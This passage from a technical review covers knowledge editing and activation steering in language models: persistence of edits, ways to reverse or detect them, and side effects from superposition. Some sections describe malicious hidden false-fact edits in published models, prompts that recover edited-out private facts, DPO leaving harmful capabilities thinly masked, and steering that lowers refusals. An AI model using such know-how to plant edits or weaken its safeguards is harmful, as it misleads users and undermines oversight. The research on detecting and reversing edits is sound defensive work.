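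The asymmetry is tentative. Han used only 12 prompts per request type for the retrained models and compared them with averages over 50 prompts for the originals. The over-helpful version had also learned from longer answers, so its answers had more room to shrink. They fell from 40 characters to 13, well below the proportionate version's 22, so the second round of training replaced one habit with another instead of restoring proportionate answers. In a second small model, the same treatment removed only 52% to 69% of the extra length.

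Glass and colleagues knew exactly what their brevity edit had written into the weights, which allows a closer look at what further training does to an earlier change. They trained each edited model in two separate ways, one using supervised fine-tuning on general instruction data and the other using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on people's preferences scores the model's answers. The table gives the mean answer length in tokens on 300 prompts that ask for a very brief summary.

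| Model | Unedited | Brevity edit | Edit, then supervised fine-tuning | Edit, then RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 |
| Mean | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

The edit shortened answers by 47 tokens on average. Supervised fine-tuning restored 8 of those tokens and RLHF restored none. The average for supervised fine-tuning doesn't show the difference between SOLAR and the Llama models described earlier. Qwen's answers also returned most of the way to their original length, but they were so short to begin with that this added only ten tokens.

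RLHF alone didn't cause the brevity, since the same training on unedited models left their answers at 95.9 tokens on average. Glass and colleagues don't report answer lengths for unedited models after supervised fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning counteracted the edit in SOLAR or would have lengthened that model's answers even without the edit.

Supervised fine-tuning moved the strength of the brevity direction in the weights back towards its original value by 0.04% on average, and by 0.1% at most. Across all runs, training changed the weights along the edited direction 2.9 times as much as along random directions. But reversing the edit requires subtracting a multiple of Wᵀd, the pattern the edit had amplified, and the changes were almost at right angles to that pattern, with a mean cosine of 0.071. Behaviour generally returned more where the training data opposed the edit.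 Glass and colleagues suspect that a recovered behaviour no longer depends on the original direction, in which case steering along it again would have little effect, but they didn't test this.

Knowledge edits can also lose their effect after later fine-tuning. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that an edit changes activations mainly from the edited layer onwards, while fine-tuning changes them across a broader range of layers. It suggests that this wider drift overwrites the edit's effect on the activations. This is compatible with the results of Glass and colleagues, because a change can persist in one set of weights while changes elsewhere outweigh its effect.

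The same may apply to preference tuning. If a tuned model returns to its old behaviour after further training, the changes that DPO made may still be there, with newer changes added on top. Neither the restored behaviour nor a small difference at the final layer would reveal this.

### From reversible behaviour to belief

Raina and colleagues take their subtraction result to mean that a model tuned with DPO "acts aligned without believing aligned". Testing this claim requires a definition of belief. One workable definition is information that the model uses consistently across paraphrased questions, inferences and tasks unlike the training examples. Under this definition, a preferred answer that appears only in familiar contexts would count as behaviour but not as belief.

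Under that definition, a shift in the final state can't show whether tuning gave the model new beliefs or only a new manner of speaking. With fixed output vectors, either kind of change can affect the next-token probabilities only by changing the final state. If a model came to represent some fact differently in its middle layers, its final states would shift too, and subtracting that shift would hide the change just as well.

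Being easy to reverse doesn't show that a change is shallow either. Subtracting a simple knowledge edit's matrix removes the edit exactly. But while the edit is in place, it changes what the model gives as a fact, which is about as close to a belief as any edit in this field gets. Anyone with a copy of the old weights can reverse any training, however deeply it changed the model.

The more modest claim that harmful capabilities survive DPO has better support. Yang and colleagues found that DPO left the neurons' vectors almost unchanged, and they suggest that harmful capabilities learned in pre-training are "merely thinly masked". If so, small disruptions anywhere in the network could bring them back, which is a good reason to retest a model's safety after any later change. But the ability to produce toxic text is not a belief, any more than the ability to write both casual and formal prose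 is. Many of the preferences that DPO teaches, such as those about tone or length, can't be true or false, so there may be no belief for the training to change.

A fairer test would use a preference with factual content. Suppose DPO teaches a model to prefer answers that say a certain bridge is closed. The model could then be asked to plan a route, estimate a journey time or explain a traffic jam, none of which resemble the training pairs. If it still sends drivers over the bridge, it has learned only to say that the bridge is closed. If it plans around the bridge, it has learned something closer to a belief, even if subtracting one vector at the final layer brings back the old routes. Raina and colleagues list stable beliefs across paraphrases and counterfactual questions as a goal for future training methods. Measuring that stability before and after DPO would test their conclusion more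 directly than the subtraction does.

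## Can an edited fact be restored?

Suppose a knowledge edit has made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the model's owner wants to restore the original answer, Paris. If the editor saved the weight change, the owner can subtract it. Otherwise the owner can edit the fact again, with Paris as the new answer, but this requires knowing which fact changed and what the model used to answer. Someone who knows neither and has only the edited weights can often restore the old answer, though not the original weights.

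### Subtracting a saved weight change

Subtracting a simple knowledge edit, u wᵀ, from the edited matrix restores the original matrix W, apart from rounding errors. This also brings back every old answer, including any about other subjects that the edit changed by accident. Undoing the edit this way only requires storing u and w. In Llama-3-8B, they have 18,432 entries together, while the edited matrix has about 59 million.

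*OneEdit* (Zhang, Xi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that automates this. It pairs the language model with a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as triples of subject, relation and object. When a user asks for a change, the system turns the request into a triple and checks whether the graph already has a different object for that subject and relation. If an earlier edit put that object there, the system fetches that edit's weight change from a cache, subtracts it, applies the new edit and stores the new change. It can also reuse stored changes, so it could, for example, replace Trump with Biden as US president and later switch back without computing another edit. For methods that change the weights directly, the cache also holds the layer's old weights, and copying these back avoids even rounding error.

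Zhang and colleagues report that this saves 40% of the editing time when two users change the same fact in turn, and 70% when three do. The times they list put the saving for three users closer to 60%. They compare a single edit in OneEdit with two or three edits in the ordinary method, so the saving applies only when the answer a user wants is already in the cache.

The OneEdit tests measured whether the model gave the newest answer and whether unrelated answers stayed the same. They did not measure whether a rollback restores the original answer, although the algebra guarantees this for a single edit. The tests used OneEdit with MEMIT, an editing method that spreads each change over several layers, and the benefit for unrelated answers depended on the model. After two rounds of edits to the same facts in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from 2021, 99% of unrelated answers were unchanged,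 compared with 42% for MEMIT alone. In Qwen2-7B, both figures were above 99%. In both models, OneEdit produced the new answer less reliably than MEMIT alone (83–85%, compared with 97–100%), partly because it sometimes extracted the wrong triple from a request.

A cache is little help against a malicious edit from outside, because the attacker has no reason to share the record.

### Editing the fact back

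A second edit can bring back the old answer without cancelling the first. ROME (rank-one model editing) makes each edit by adding a matrix of the form u wᵀ to one layer. Two edits about the same subject use nearly the same w, so together they add roughly (u₁ + u₂)wᵀ, which is zero only if u₂ = −u₁. But ROME chooses u₂ to make the old answer very likely, and many values of u₂ do that. The procedure doesn't require the one that restores the layer's original output.

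The difference between restoring the top answer and restoring the original probabilities matters most when a question has several correct answers. For example, "Scranton", "Pennsylvania" and "America" all correctly answer where Joe Biden was born. Suppose the original model gives them probabilities of 40%, 20% and 10%. If someone edits the birthplace to another city and then back to Scranton, the model may give Scranton a probability of 95%, which leaves at most 5% for the other two.

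Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, use the term Round-Edit for changing a fact and then changing it back. They built a set of questions that each have several correct answers, changed one of those answers to something else, changed it back and compared the model with the original. The edited answer is close in meaning to the other correct ones in the easy half of the set, but not in the hard half.

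Distortion is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the probabilities of the correct answers before and after, and is zero if their relative probabilities are unchanged. The ignore rate is the share of the other correct answers that became less likely than in the original model, and the failure rate is the share of questions where more than half of them did. The table gives distortion and the ignore rate, with the easy half before the slash and the hard half after it. Distortion appears to be multiplied by 100, since the divergence cannot exceed 1.

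| Editing method | Ignore rate, GPT2-XL | Ignore rate, GPT-J | Distortion, GPT2-XL | Distortion, GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 74% / 81% | 96% / 97% | 6.5 / 11.4 | 9.6 / 16.1 |
| MEND | 88% / 91% | 91% / 88% | 6.5 / 9.7 | 8.6 / 14.4 |
| ROME | 67% / 74% | 67% / 79% | 7.8 / 14.9 | 6.9 / 14.0 |
| MEMIT | 50% / 53% | 57% / 72% | 5.9 / 10.3 | 6.4 / 13.5 |
| MEMIT, several answers at once | 5% / 3% | 2% / 4% | 3.1 / 2.7 | 2.1 / 2.7 |

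MEND trains a separate network to convert the gradients for a new fact into a weight change. The failure rates, which are not in the table, are within five percentage points of the ignore rates.

The ignore rate counts every drop in probability, however small. If the probabilities had drifted at random, about half would have fallen, so the rates of 50% and 53% for MEMIT in GPT2-XL are not evidence of a systematic loss. The rates of 90% or more for fine-tuning and MEND are clear evidence of one. Distortion was also greater in the hard half for every ordinary method. An answer close in meaning to the edited one may gain probability along with it, while an unrelated answer tends to lose probability.

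The last row shows the remedy Li and colleagues propose, editing the fact back to three correct answers at once. This nearly eliminates the losses, but it overshoots. An ignore rate of 3% means that almost all the other correct answers are now at least as likely as they were in the original model, which may be an improvement but doesn't restore the original state. In the hard half with GPT-J, edits also succeeded less often with the remedy (80%, compared with almost 100% for ordinary MEMIT).

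Li and colleagues describe the damage as potentially irreversible, but their experiment shows only that a second edit doesn't reverse it. Subtracting both weight changes would. The percentages are mainly of historical interest because GPT2-XL and GPT-J date from 2019 and 2021, but the cause of the distortion applies to any editing method that targets a likely answer instead of the layer's old output.

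Jiang and colleagues (2026) used re-editing as a baseline for their own method. In GPT2-XL edited with ROME, re-editing left 85% of the answers to other edited facts unchanged, compared with 74% for their method. These results don't show how re-editing affects other correct answers to the same question.

### Restoring a fact from the edited weights alone

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, assume that the original matrix is gone and that nobody knows which fact changed. Their method has three steps:

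1. Split the edited matrix into a sum of simple matrices, W' = σ₁a₁b₁ᵀ + σ₂a₂b₂ᵀ + ..., in which all the a vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other, and so do the b vectors. The numbers σ are the singular values, in order from largest to smallest.
2. Delete the first k terms.
3. Put the remaining matrix into the model in place of W' and ask questions as usual.

This works because a ROME edit is a single term of this kind, with a singular value equal to the length of u times the length of w. That one term has to override what the model learned in training, so it tends to be large. Suppose W has singular values of 3, 2 and 1, and the edit adds a term of size 10 at right angles to the others. The edited matrix then has singular values of 10, 3, 2 and 1, and deleting the largest term restores W exactly. If the edit has a size of only 2.5, it is the second largest term, and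 deleting the two largest also removes the original term of size 3. Real edits are not at right angles to everything else in the matrix, so they can also spread over several terms.

How clearly the edit stands out depends on the model. Youssef and colleagues compared the first terms with the true weight change. In GPT2-XL, the first term was almost parallel to the true change, with a maximum cosine similarity of 0.98 between their rows. In GPT-J, the first two terms had similarities of 0.77 and 0.45, and in Llama-3-8B the first four had similarities between 0.20 and 0.37.

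They then tried to reverse 310 ROME edits in each model, one at a time. They counted an edit as reversed if the model's next token was the same as before the edit. The table shows the results at the best k for each model, along with those for single MEND and MEMIT edits.

| Editing method and model | Terms deleted (k) | Original token returned | Edited answer remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT2-XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% |
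| ROME, GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| ROME, Llama-3-8B | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 62.9% | 26.1% |
| MEND, GPT2-XL | 1 | 74.4% | 0.0% |
| MEND, GPT-J | 1 | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| MEMIT, Mistral-7B | 56 | 74.8% | 1.8% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B | 33 | 54.9% | 6.1% |

A corrected version of ROME gave nearly the same results as ROME. AlphaEdit, which restricts each change to directions that should leave other stored facts alone, was harder to reverse. Its edits are less prominent among the largest terms, so the best results required deleting 475 terms in GPT2-XL, which reversed 81% of edits, and 2,162 in Llama-3-8B, which reversed 64%. The reversal method also worked on batches of 1,000 edits, reversing 47% to 67% of edits made with MEMIT and 63% to 81% of those made with AlphaEdit.

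Removing an edit was easier than restoring the original answer. After the deletion, GPT-J gave the edited answer in only 2% of cases, but in another 18% it gave neither the edited answer nor the original.

Comparing only the first token also makes the results look better than they are. Before one of the edits, Llama 3 continued "Tim Tebow plays" with "for the New York Mets". After the reversal, it wrote "for the New York Jets". This counts as a success because both continuations begin with "for". Comparing the full next-token probabilities is more informative. In GPT-J, the reversal reduced their divergence from the original model from 11.6 to 0.2, so the model came close to its old behaviour on these prompts. In Qwen2.5, the divergence fell only from 9.0 to 1.5.

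Choosing k is also difficult. Youssef and colleagues report the best k for facts whose original answers they knew, which a real user would not know. The results for ROME change little once k reaches about 12, but those for MEND depend heavily on k. In GPT-J, deleting one term reversed 71% of MEND edits, but deleting two reversed only 11%. Someone who doesn't know which editing method an attacker used could easily pick a bad value.

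Each deleted term may also contain original knowledge. With 15 terms deleted, Llama 3 did as well on six language and knowledge tests as it had with the ROME edits in place. That is reassuring for small values of k, but it is little evidence of what happens when 2,162 terms are deleted, more than half of those in the matrix.

The same prominence can reveal that someone has edited a matrix. Youssef and colleagues varied k from 0 to 15 and counted how many different continuations GPT-J gave for unrelated text. The average was 2.5 with edited weights and 1.4 with the originals. They also trained models to predict the new answer from the edited matrix, which worked for at least 88% of ROME edits but only 2–3% of AlphaEdit edits. Finding "Rome" helps narrow down which fact changed, but it doesn't reveal that the old answer was "Paris".

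### Is the old fact still in the model?

If deleting a few terms brings back Paris, the information must have survived somewhere in the edited model. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) show in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* that the original answer can return even with every edited weight in place. They trained a prefix of 16 vectors, which the model reads before the question as if they were extra words. Training used 1,000 edited facts and rewarded the original answer over the edited one. It also used the original model's output probabilities, so someone without that model couldn't repeat the procedure exactly.

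They then tested the prefix on 1,000 other edited facts, using GPT2-XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 with five editing methods (MEMIT, AlphaEdit, PRUNE, RECT and CoME). With the prefix, the edited model's top prediction matched the original model's for an average of 80.07% of these facts. An earlier method, which learns a mask that switches off some of the edited weights, reached 73% on the same tests. Prefixes trained on one editing method also worked on the others, with average rates of 74% to 83%.

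A version of the prompt made of ordinary text tokens recovered 49.0%. Finding such a prompt requires access to the model's internals, but anyone can then paste it into a text box. This is a concern if the edit was meant to remove private information.

The prefix can't contain the answers to the test facts, because it was trained on different ones. Some answers may be guesses, since a French-sounding name suggests a native French speaker, but the original model's answers may have been guesses in those cases too. The result is good evidence that edited models retain much of the old information, though it is less clear where they retain it.

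The edit may only suppress the fact. For the Eiffel Tower's key k, the edited layer still computes the old value Wk and then adds (w·k)u. If the prefix changes the key so that w·k becomes small, the edit has little effect and the layer can output roughly the old value. In models edited with MEMIT, Baser and colleagues found that the prefix reduced the size of the edit's contribution by 82% in GPT2-XL, 87% in GPT-J and 64% in Llama 3. However, the reduction was about as large for facts that the prefix failed to recover, so it can't fully explain why other facts were recovered.

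The other possibility is that the model also stores the fact outside the edited layers, and the prefix strengthens this second source. Results from unedited models give this some support. The same prefixes raised the average share of questions these models answered correctly from 35.8% to 55.1%, as judged by another language model. Unedited models have no edit to suppress, so the prefixes also help models recall facts in general.

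Part of this gain may come from the form of the answers. Under a stricter measure, which requires the continuation to begin with the reference answer, the average rose from 21.1% to 50.9%. This suggests that the prefix also leads the model to give the answer first.

On the stricter measure, the prefix trained on MEMIT edits raised the share of Llama 3's continuations that began with the reference answer from 29% to 72%, so at least 43% of continuations began differently than before. Yet the recovery rate was 84%, meaning that the edited model with this prefix matched the original model's top prediction on 84% of facts. These figures are hard to reconcile if both tests used the same questions and the original model had no prefix. If the original model also had the prefix, the 84% would show that the edit no longer mattered, but not that the old behaviour had returned.

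Baser and colleagues caution that recovering an answer doesn't show that the old knowledge is intact in any particular place. One could test this by using the prefix while deleting the edited layers' output for the subject, including the old value Wk. If the model still answered "Paris", other parts of it must be supplying the answer. Until someone runs this test, the results support the claim that the old fact is recoverable after editing, but they don't show whether it was suppressed in the edited layers or recovered from a second copy elsewhere.

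### How hard is it to reverse a weight edit?

In *EditRisk-Bench*, a benchmark for malicious knowledge edits, Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) write that weight edits are "difficult to revert without access to original model states". They report no measurement of this to compare with the 94% that Youssef and colleagues report, which their statement seems to contradict. They report testing reversal only for in-context edits, which put the false fact in the prompt and leave the weights unchanged. Special prompts brought back some of the original answers, but not reliably.

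Their statement about weight edits fits the state of research shortly before the 94% result. The same group's earlier paper on the risks of knowledge editing, *Position* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), noted that reversal methods existed only for in-context edits and called for work on reversing weight edits.

The choice of model and editing method explains much of the remaining difference. The 94% comes from single ROME edits in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT2-XL. Mao and colleagues mainly used ROME and MEMIT on larger models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families. Youssef and colleagues tested some of the same combinations, and their reversal rates for these ranged from 55% to 80%. "Difficult" fairly describes the lower end of that range but is too pessimistic for ROME edits in Llama 3.

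"Reversing an edit" may also mean different things in the two papers. Methods that work from the edited model alone often restore the old answer, but none of them recovers the original weights.

The original weights are often easy to find, because many edited models are copies of public ones. *Position* describes a harder case, in which an attacker fine-tunes a public model to summarise news, hides a false fact in it and publishes the result. Going back to the public model would remove both the false fact and the summarising skill that people downloaded the new model for. Reversal from the edited weights alone would be most useful here. However, Youssef and colleagues edited published models without such fine-tuning, so their success rates may not apply to this case.

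## Why does changing one feature change others?

Deleting the largest terms of an edited weight matrix can remove original knowledge along with the edit, and steering a model towards positive sentiment can make it refuse fewer harmful requests. Superposition, the usual explanation, contributes to these side effects by making the directions of different features overlap. But measured overlap predicts the side effects of real edits poorly. These effects also depend on which features tend to occur together, what later layers compute from the edit, and how well the steering vector captures the intended feature.

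### More features than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to compress a list of feature values x into a shorter vector h and then recover the list:

h = W x

x' = max(0, Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, so h is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. To read a feature, the network takes the inner product of h with that feature's direction, adds a learned constant from b, and sets negative results to zero.

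When a network had only two dimensions to store five features, the number it stored depended on how rare the features were. When all of them were usually present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When the features were rarer, it used superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions. It stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions when each feature was absent 80% of the time, and all five as a pentagon when each was absent 90% of the time.

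Superposition works because the features are rare. Overlap does harm only when a feature that is present leaks into another's readout. The cutoff at zero hides every negative leak, and a negative constant in b also hides small positive ones. Elhage and colleagues show that without the cutoff, storing more features than there are dimensions never helps. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report that when two features share one dimension, a readout with a cutoff recovers both almost perfectly as they become rarer, but every linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

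A language model's activation space has far more dimensions than a plane, and the number of directions that can be nearly at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The overlaps between its features can therefore be much smaller than those in a pentagon, but there may be many more of them.

To see what overlap does to an edit, let dᵢ and dⱼ be the unit directions of two features, and read feature j as dⱼ·h. After adding a dᵢ, the readout is

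dⱼ·(h + a dᵢ) = dⱼ·h + a (dᵢ·dⱼ)

so feature j changes by a times the cosine between the two directions. With a cosine of 0.3 and a = 4, the change is 1.2. This is first-order interference, and it also occurs between the keys of stored facts and between steering vectors that someone adds together. If the readout isn't linear, the same formula holds approximately for small edits, with the gradient of feature j's readout in place of dⱼ.

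The formula predicts that side effects grow with the strength of an edit and change sign when the edit does. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) found signs of both in two Gemma models. For methods with adjustable strength, side effects generally grew along with the effect on the target. Some weak edits improved unrelated measures, and reversing the edit's direction removed or reversed those gains. A general disturbance of the model would not explain this pattern.

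### Subtracting more than is there

Three equally important and equally rare features in a plane are best arranged 120 degrees apart, which gives each pair a cosine of −0.5. The table shows what happens to an activation that contains none of the three (h = 0) when b = 0.

| Edit | Readouts before the cutoff | Readouts after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Add 2d₁ | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 |
| Subtract 2d₁ | −2, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |

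Adding the direction has no visible side effects because both leaks are negative and the cutoff hides them. Subtracting 2 along the same direction raises each of the other features by 1. The two edits therefore don't have opposite effects on the features the network reads, even though they change the activation by exactly opposite amounts.

If the first feature has a value of 2, subtracting 2d₁ removes it. The other features appear only when the amount subtracted exceeds the first feature's value. This happens when a fixed vector is subtracted at a token where the feature is absent.

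Projection avoids overshooting, but projecting out an absent feature can still weaken one that is present. Suppose only the second feature is present, with a value of 2, so that h = 2d₂. The activation's score along d₁ is −1. Projecting out d₁ brings this score to zero by adding d₁ to the activation, which lowers the second feature's readout from 2 to 1.5.

Two features in opposite directions are the extreme case. Suppose feature 1 points along d₁ and feature 2 along −d₁. Subtracting 2d₁ from an activation of 3d₁ weakens feature 1 from 3 to 1, but subtracting 5d₁ leaves −2d₁, which expresses feature 2 with a value of 2. The activation also can't represent both features at once, because equal amounts cancel.

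Subtracting too much of one feature can bring up the feature in the opposite direction, which may be what the user wants. Elhage and colleagues found that in toy networks, features that rarely occur together tend to end up in opposite directions when they have to share space. Formal and casual tone may be such a pair, in which case subtracting one would produce the other. But independent features also formed opposite pairs in the toy networks. If a language model happened to pair casual tone with chemistry, subtracting too much casual tone would bring up chemistry. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how much of this geometry carries over to real networks.

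*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) found a similar result in language models. It steered two reasoning models along directions for mathematical concepts, then ran the resulting text through the unsteered model and measured how strongly the text expressed 136 concepts. At a strength of 0.3, steering moved the target concept in the intended direction for 48 of 53 concepts in the larger model and 36 in the smaller one. But subtracting a broad concept at a strength of 1.3 raised the readouts of all concepts, including the subtracted one. Closely related concepts rose by 25 to 143 standard deviations and the others by 0.8 to 9.5 on average. Shifts of 25 standard deviations or more are hardly possible in normal text, so the edit may have damaged the writing as well as revealing overlaps between concepts.

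### Why sparse autoencoders misread steering vectors

One could try to predict a steering vector's side effects by splitting it into the features of a sparse autoencoder and seeing what else it contains. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, tried this with a vector for accepting correction in Gemma 2 2B and found two reasons why the result is misleading.

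One reason an autoencoder can give misleading feature values for a steering vector is that it learns from whole activations, while a steering vector is a difference between activations. Every activation contains some components that are present whatever the text. For example, typical activations are strongly negative along the direction of feature 4888, and the encoder compensates by adding a constant of about 86. Subtraction removes this negative component from the steering vector, but the encoder still adds the constant. It therefore gave feature 4888 a value of 95 for the steering vector and 89 for a vector of zeros. Making the steering vector longer doesn't restore the missing component.

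The other reason is that the autoencoder allows only positive amounts of each feature, but a steering vector both adds and removes features. Of the features active on either side of the training pairs, 51.2% were more active on the side without the behaviour, so the vector should have negative amounts of them, which the autoencoder sets to zero. For seven behaviours, between 44 and 58 of the 100 features that differed most were negative.

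A negative amount of one feature can also appear as a positive amount of another. Feature 14004 was active when the model refused correction, so the vector points away from it. Feature 3517 was rarely active on either side of the pairs, but its direction has a cosine of −0.82 with that of feature 14004. The autoencoder therefore represents the negative amount of 14004 as a positive amount of 3517. Mayne and colleagues suggest running the autoencoder on both sides of each pair and then subtracting the results, which would allow negative amounts, but they left testing this to later work.

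They also point out that both readings could be right. Adding the vector to an activation that contains feature 14004 would weaken that feature, while adding it to one that contains neither feature might switch on feature 3517. In the example of opposite pairs, subtracting 2d₁ weakens feature 1 if the activation is at 3 and expresses feature 2 if it is at 0. A vector's effect may therefore depend on the input, so no single list of features would describe the vector for every input.

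### Overlap between features that never occur together

A cosine gives the same weight to two features that occur together constantly and two that never do. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, propose a measure that takes this into account:

effective interference = cosine × share of inputs where both are active × average product of their values there

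Suppose two features have a cosine of 0.3 and are both active on one token in a thousand, and the product of their activations on those tokens averages 4. Their effective interference is 0.3 × 0.001 × 4 = 0.0012. Two other features have a cosine of 0.05 but are both active on half of all tokens, with the same average product. Their effective interference is 0.05 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.1, about 80 times as much.

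Costa and Tolooshams trained sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features, about 40 of them active per token, on the activations of a small Pythia model. During training, the overall overlap between directions rose, while effective interference peaked and then fell. Training seems to have separated features that often occur together and left the others overlapping.

If language models arrange their features in the same way, the arrangement suits the combinations of features found in ordinary text, but not necessarily those created by an edit. Adding a casual tone to a legal contract, for example, combines features that rarely occur together, so an overlap that was harmless in training may cause side effects. Low effective interference on ordinary text therefore doesn't guarantee that an edit will have few side effects. Effective interference also describes how an autoencoder rebuilds activations,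 and Costa and Tolooshams caution that it doesn't show whether an interaction is good or bad for the model's behaviour.

### Effects that run only one way

Adding feature A can change feature B by a different amount than adding B changes A, even though the cosine between them is the same in either order. For each feature, a sparse autoencoder has an encoder vector w, which it uses to detect the feature, and a decoder direction d, which it uses to rebuild the activation. Adding a unit of A changes the readout of B by w_B·d_A, while adding a unit of B changes the readout of A by w_A·d_B.

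For example, suppose features A and B have decoder directions d_A = (1, 0) and d_B = (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine of 0.6, and readout vectors w_A = (1, −0.75) and w_B = d_B. Adding 2d_A raises the readout of B by 1.2, but adding 2d_B leaves the readout of A unchanged. Costa and Tolooshams found that when training could adjust each feature's two vectors separately, features that were often and strongly active together tended to have overlapping decoder directions but very little leakage into each other's readouts. Estimating interference from the overlap between decoder directions alone can therefore overstate it.

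One-way effects also occur in the behaviour of steered models. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, built difference-of-means vectors for up to 52 behaviours in each of three models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They steered along one vector at a time, and another language model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on each of 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs they tested showed a side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the usable range of steering strengths, compared with about 0.007 for random directions.

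Among pairs of features that affected each other, 18% to 26% had effects of opposite sign. In the smallest Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. No symmetric measure, such as cosine similarity, can predict both effects. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of five alternative versions explained 23%. A common safety check, the cosine between a steering vector and the refusal direction, showed no positive correlation with the measured effect on refusal, so a low cosine is little evidence that an edit will leave refusal unchanged.

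### The same edit in different contexts

Subtracting a feature changes the activation along one fixed direction, but later layers process the change together with the rest of the context. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same sparse autoencoder feature in up to 64 contexts where it was active, recorded how the logits of all tokens changed each time, and checked whether the changes pointed in the same direction. They did this for three types of autoencoder, each with about 65,000 features, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

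The starting features were selected for their role in recalling which country a city is in. Removing one of them rarely had much the same effect everywhere. Among features with enough data, the changes shared a single direction for only 5 of 7,715, 14 of 1,167 and 6 of 1,750 in the three autoencoders. Between 14% and 36% showed some simpler structure, usually spread over several directions. For instance, removing a feature for France might favour another country in one sentence and another language in a different one.

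Features that support an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, had even less consistent effects, because copying "apple" and copying "car" have to raise different logits. Only 3 of 239 such features had effects along a single direction. Features of this kind were still important. In one task, removing nine of them together lowered accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing nine random features with similar activity left it at 94% on average.

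A feature can therefore have a clear meaning and a strong effect but still have unpredictable side effects. The exact proportions are less certain because the tests use strict thresholds, left many features unclassified (including 159 of the 239), and cover only one layer of one model.

### Can anyone forecast side effects?

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to identify in advance which features would be safe to steer with. Duan added 300 features, one at a time, to each of four models and measured two things:

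- **Stability** is how closely the change in the logits in each context lines up with the average change. A value of 1 means that the edit always pushes the output along the same line.
- **Collateral spread** is the number of other features, in a later layer, that move by more than a small threshold. The main version divides this by the size of the edit's effect on the logits, so that weak edits don't look clean merely because they do little.

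By the first-order formula, adding feature i should disturb many later features if its direction overlaps with many of the gradients that determine them. Duan therefore measured three predictors that don't require steering the model: how crowded each feature's neighbourhood is (its average absolute cosine with its nearest neighbours), how often it is active together with others, and how strongly its direction affects the logits directly.

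Duan trained a simple regression on some of the features, used it to rank others, and steered on new text with those ranked cleanest and messiest. The table shows the results and the strongest single predictor in each model, with that predictor's correlation with collateral spread or, for Gemma, with stability. An asterisk marks differences that could be due to chance.

| Model | Strongest predictor | Stability, clean / messy | Collateral spread, clean / messy |
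|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Crowded neighbourhood (0.47) | 0.61 / 0.54 | 3.49 / 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | Direct effect on logits (0.39) | 0.88 / 0.80 | 0.68 / 0.71* |
| Gemma-2-2B | Length of encoder vector (0.35) | 0.17 / 0.21* | 0.43 / 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct effect on logits (0.46) | 0.22 / 0.21* | 0.21 / 0.28 |

The forecasts are informative in every model, but no single rule works for all four. Geometric measures alone predicted collateral spread well in GPT-2 (a correlation of 0.51) and hardly at all in Pythia (0.09). The selected features did better on both measures only in GPT-2. When Duan replaced Llama's autoencoder with one four times as large, the forecasts still worked, but the selected features' advantage became less stable. So which features count as clean depends partly on the autoencoder.

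The low stability in Gemma and Llama matters as much as the difference between the groups. Even the features rated clean had a stability of about 0.2, so they changed the output in largely different directions from one context to the next. This agrees with what Hoang and colleagues found.

Ong and colleagues had more success with whole behaviours by predicting how later layers would change the edit. Using unsteered text, they learned a map from activations at the steering layer to activations four or five layers later. They passed each steering vector through this map, then used a simple classifier for each behaviour to predict whether that behaviour would increase or decrease. For side effects it flagged as major, the method predicted the direction correctly in 68% to 78% of cases. This makes it useful for deciding what to test before using a steering vector. The size of a side effect depended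 mainly on the affected behaviour, since some behaviours shift under almost any edit.

### When the steering vector is contaminated

Side effects can also come from accidental differences between the two sets of examples used to compute a steering vector. If most of the casual examples are about sport and most of the formal ones are about law, steering towards a casual tone also steers towards sport, even in a model that represents tone and topic as perpendicular directions.

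Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) created this problem on purpose in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. They took ten concepts from a steering benchmark and grouped the example prompts into five topics. They then built two steering vectors for each concept, one from examples with the natural mix of topics and one from the same number of examples, about 90% of them from a single topic. Each vector was the average activation for the concept minus the average over all concepts.

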